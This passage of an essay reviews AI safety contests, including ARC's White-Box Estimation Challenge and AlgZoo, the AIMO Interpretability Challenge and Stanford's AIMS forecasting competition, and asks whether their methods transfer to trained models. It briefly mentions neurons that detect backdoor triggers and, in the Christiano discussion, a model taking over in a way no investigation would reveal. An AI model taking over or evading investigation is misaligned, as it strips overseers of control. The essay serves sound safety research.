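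It also did not expect cumulant propagation to work in that setting, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. So the sponsor used a different method from the one Phase 2 entrants spent months improving in the one case with trained weights where it reports substantial progress. A better Phase 2 score is not in itself progress on the later steps, though the entrants' work may still help, since the sponsor also talks of adapting cumulant propagation to follow the departures that matter.

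In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another using a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them instead of examples. This worked, though no better than ordinary training.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* provides a more direct test, using very small trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One way to judge an explanation of such a network is by the squared error of the estimate it gives for a certain amount of compute, much as in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. A poor explanation can still count as mechanistic. For example, if a network has to choose among ten numbers, one can estimate its accuracy at 10% without analysing it.

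Paul Christiano, the organisation's executive director, says it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one for surprising patterns in their fields. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

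In the discussion of that post, someone who had worked on the challenge said they had a tool that calculates an AlgZoo network's exact accuracy from its 432 parameters. This would be a case of contest work carrying over to a trained network, but they have kept the code private, so the claim is hard to assess.

Another commenter objected that even a complete account of a model's calculations would not show which outcomes people find acceptable, because that depends on facts about people. Christiano had suggested asking the estimator about something people could judge, such as the chance that an incident would look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. He acknowledged that this is "far from bulletproof", since a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

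### Which contest techniques need random weights

Some of the entrants' published techniques would run unchanged on a trained network, but that alone does not make them useful for safety.

| Technique | Does it rely on random weights? | Likely use on a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and quasi-Monte Carlo sampling | No | Works for ordinary averages, but misses rare behaviour |
| Fixed grids of input directions | For the proofs that they are near-optimal | Works, with unknown accuracy |
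| Skipping rarely active neurons | No | Saves compute, but may remove the neurons that matter |
| Strassen multiplication | No | Saves operations in any large matrix product |
| Covariance and cumulant propagation | For their accuracy | Runs, but may leave out important terms |
| Fitted constants and learned estimators | Yes | Needs many similar networks to fit on |

Grid entries also averaged exactly over the length of the input. That shortcut fails on most trained networks because they add constants to their weighted sums.

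Skipping neurons helped the best published entries in Phase 1, but it could be harmful in a safety method. A neuron that fires on one input in a thousand adds little to an ordinary average, but it may be the one that detects a backdoor's trigger. Even in random networks, such neurons mattered more than their activity would suggest. jamesrahenry describes an experiment by ely2sh, who ran 1,024 trial inputs and skipped neurons that fired fewer than a set number of times. Raising that threshold from 1 to 8 hardly changed the error, but the error doubled at 16 and was more than 50 times larger at 64.

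Fitted constants are common in entries that calculate. 504aldo used 16 of them, and Team Puffi fitted its mechanistic estimator on 160 public networks. Pepper trained the whole propagation rule, and the *Phase 1 write-up* of submission 317660 describes a sampler with a correction trained in advance. All of these relied on an unlimited supply of networks from the same distribution, which is easy to get when the weights are random but not when the target is a company's latest model, because the company has trained only one.

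jamesrahenry, whose full name is James Henry, discusses this limit in the write-up of an entry with 512 fitted constants. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, calls the need for a population of similar networks the main obstacle to using the method on trained ones. Saved copies from different points in training might serve, or several models of the same design, but then it is unclear what the fitted constants would mean.

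Henry expects some findings about errors to carry over better than the method itself. One is that a deep chain of approximations, in which errors partly cancel, tolerates random noise much better than bias. Henry tried a filter that reduced random noise in the estimator's inputs. It cut the output's squared error from noise by 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ but added 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ from bias, about 16 times as much. Henry's explanation for this doesn't depend on the weights being random, but nobody has yet tested it on a trained network.

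Henry also suggests using the random-network calculation as a baseline. This could keep analysts from assuming, as they sometimes do, that training produced the unusual patterns they find in a model. By one count of such patterns, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, averaged 24 significant ones per layer after training, but 111 when Henry gave it random weights.

### Metrics that any stronger model would improve

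A method can also appear to transfer because the entrant used a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the same models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

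For example, consider five models ranked from least to most capable. If their ranks on a safety test are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the rank correlation with capability is 0.9, and the test adds little to what a general exam shows. If their ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is −0.3, so the test measures something other than capability. Five models are far too few for a firm conclusion, so a study of this kind needs dozens.

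Ren and colleagues propose that safety research should aim at goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Applying this too strictly could mean dismissing real improvements, since more capable models may be safer in some respects, for example because they misunderstand fewer instructions. But a contest has little reason to reward improvements that correlate strongly with capability, because AI companies will work on capability anyway.

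If entrants in a safety contest can choose their own model, and the metric rises with capability, the easiest way to improve a score is to switch to a more capable model. The organisers could require everyone to use the same model, or score each entry against what its model's capability would predict. Suppose an honesty test typically gives a score of 60 plus a fifth of a model's score on a general exam. An entry whose model scores 80 on the exam should get 76 for honesty, and one whose model scores 60 should get 72. If the first gets 77 and the second gets 75, the second ranks higher under this method because it beats its predicted score by 3 points, while the first beats its own by 1. Entrants might then look for models that happen to do badly on the exam, so the organisers would have to choose the exam carefully.

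The White-Box Estimation Challenge is less exposed to this because entrants submit estimators, which are all tested on the same networks. Better language models still help entrants write better estimators, but the sponsor at least receives the estimator.

### Two contests from 2026

Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics contest for AI systems. It asks for a method that can tell whether a model's answer to a problem comes from robust reasoning. The organisers rank entrants by how accurately they identify the "robust" model in each pair, where the other model is "spurious". The robust model is the highest-ranked Olympiad entry that passes all the organisers' checks. The spurious model is the highest-ranked entry that they have shown to rely on at least one misleading pattern, which they test for by changing the problem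 and seeing how the answer changes.

The test set is hidden, and entries run on the organisers' servers without internet access. But the organisers promise that the validation set, which entrants can study, "will cover all types of models contained in the test set". This makes the contest fairer, but it also means the ranking mostly measures performance on new cases of familiar types. If the same models, or closely related ones, appear in both sets, an entry might learn to recognise the model instead of its reasoning, much as the 2022 backdoor detectors recognised patterns in the weights. Adding models of a type entrants had never seen to the test set would test for this.

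The labels also have limits, because a model that passes every check may still rely on a pattern that nobody thought to check for. But the models are large reasoning systems that teams built to win a different contest, which makes them more realistic than networks with planted backdoors.

In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) asks entrants to forecast whether an AI system answered a question correctly, without running the system. A system here means a model with its settings and the software that runs it, so one model can appear as several systems. The questions come from outside the released training data, and each submission is tested on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded answers. Entrants cannot choose which systems to forecast.

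AIMS uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

With this formula, entrants do best by giving their honest estimate. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21 on average, where lower is better. A forecast of 1 scores 0.30 on average, so exaggerated confidence makes the score worse.

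AIMS calculates the score separately for each system, which makes it easier to spot entrants who know only each system's overall success rate. Suppose one system gets 90% of questions right and another gets 20%, with equal numbers of questions for each. An entrant who always forecasts 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second scores 0.09 and 0.16, an average of 0.125. That is half the score of someone who always says 0.5, yet the entrant knows nothing about which questions either system gets wrong. An entrant who scores 0.06 on the first system, rather than 0.09, has learned something about the questions.

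The rules allow entrants to call commercial language models at their own expense, but not to search the web. A stronger model might improve the forecasts without any new idea from the entrant. AIMS requires the ten best teams to publish their code, which should help others work out how much of a result came from the model.

Forecasting new questions is a useful form of transfer, and predicting where a system will fail is close to what safety testers want. But the Brier score is poor at distinguishing good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If a system does something catastrophic once in 1,000 tasks, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.001 scores 0.000999 on average, and one who says it will never happen scores 0.001. The difference of 0.000001 is far too small to detect with 1,000 recorded answers.
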